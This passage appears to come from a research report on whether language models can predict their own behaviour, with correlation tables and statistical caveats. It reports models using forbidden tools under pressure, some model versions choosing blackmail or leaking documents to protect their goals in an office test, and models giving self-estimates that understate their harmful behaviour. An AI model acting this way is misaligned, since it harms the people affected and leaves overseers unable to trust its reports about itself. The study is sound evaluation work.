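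The correlation depends on whether the model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, not on whether it gets the overall level right. Suppose it gives in on 40% of law questions, 25% of history questions and 10% of maths questions, but predicts 20%, 10% and 0%. The correlation is 1, although the predictions are 15 percentage points too low on average. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero because its predictions don't rank the subjects.

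In the main comparison, the researchers asked a model either what it would do itself or what capable AI agents in general would do, and kept the rest of the question the same. They also varied how much information the predictor had. The table gives the average correlations between the predictions and the tested model's behaviour.

| Information | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Another source |
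|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | Other models' answers about themselves: +0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | Not tested | A different model with the same record: +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | Other models' answers about themselves: +0.35 |

More information helped, but asking about "you" did not. When the exact questions were shown, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 was not statistically significant. A record of past behaviour was also at least as useful to another model as to the model it described.

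The two averages hide differences between the tests. In the test of whether models use forbidden tools under pressure, their answers about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only +0.06, compared with +0.43 for their answers about AI agents in general. When given only a description of the situation, models almost always said they would not use the forbidden tools. Answers about themselves did better on two tests in which the model works as an airline's customer service agent, but each of those correlations is based on only seven conditions.

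The +0.35 needs careful reading. It is the correlation for the average of the other models' self-predictions, and averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers. If ten predictions each had a correlation of 0.24 with the behaviour and 0.4 with one another, their average would have a correlation of

0.24 × √(10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4)) ≈ 0.35.

So the other models don't necessarily know the tested model better than it knows itself. A fairer test is to compare each model's self-predictions, taken one at a time, with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25. Models' answers about AI agents in general also fit their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by a similarly small margin, so even the 0.02 difference is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

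### What is specific to the model

If all models behaved alike, there would be nothing specific for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56.

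The estimate was only about 0.04 for the test of exam knowledge, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Self-knowledge would therefore add very little to a prediction based on what is hard for every model. The estimate was about 0.97 for an airline test, where models differ much more and self-knowledge could have helped more. But the models saw only the opening of a long conversation, so their poor predictions could also reflect how hard such conversations are to forecast.

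Across all nine tests, the other models' average behaviour, which can be measured without asking the tested model anything, had a correlation of +0.53 with the tested model's behaviour. After accounting for that average, a model's predictions about itself, made with the exact questions in view, still had a correlation of +0.12 with its behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly from the tests of sycophancy and demographic bias. This small remainder could include some self-knowledge, but the predictions could also reflect something in the questions that affects the model's behaviour and doesn't show in the other models' average.

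A model's account of itself can therefore be right because it is true of AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn this general picture from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. The predictions can still help someone identify which situations are risky for assistants of this kind. But they are a poor way to choose between two models, and they are most likely to fail for a model that behaves unusually, when a warning would matter most.

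On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description and asked about "you" estimated a rate 15 percentage points lower on average than they did for AI agents in general. These self-estimates were also lower than the models' actual rates, so they were inaccurate even if the tested models behaved better than most.

Larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with six smaller models on four of the tests. The difference in the correlation for self-reports was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a small improvement is still possible.

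Training a model on records of its own behaviour worked better, but only for the kind of prediction it was trained to make. The training also changed the behaviour. A model might learn from its record that it gives in on 30% of law questions and repeat that figure accurately, even though the training has lowered the actual rate to 20%.

### Explaining a mismatch

When a model calls itself cautious but acts recklessly, the mismatch may come from the questionnaire. An item like "I am cautious" doesn't mention specific situations such as card games, and the same mismatch is common in people. An investigator can ask about the trait in several formats and check whether the answers agree. In Contreras's study, the answers did not agree.

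The behaviour may also depend on the situation. The clearest example is sycophancy, which Kocielnik and colleagues measured with and without the questionnaire in the conversation. A model's behaviour in one type of session didn't predict its behaviour in the other, so no single rating of sycophancy could have been right for both. This explanation is less convincing for guardedness, because human raters saw fairly stable differences between models across a range of requests.

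The evidence that a model's self-description is false is strongest when the question describes the situation in full and the behaviour can be measured. One of Blandfort and Pawar's tests puts a model in an office where it could blackmail someone or leak documents to protect its goals. The researchers showed the models the complete instructions and emails and asked how often they would take the harmful action, and the predictions stayed close to 0%. Five of the 12 versions never took it, so 0% was correct for them, but the other seven took it in some conditions, so predicting 0% throughout was false. The experiments could not fully separate a model that misreports what it would do from one that doesn't know, so the false predictions were not necessarily lies.
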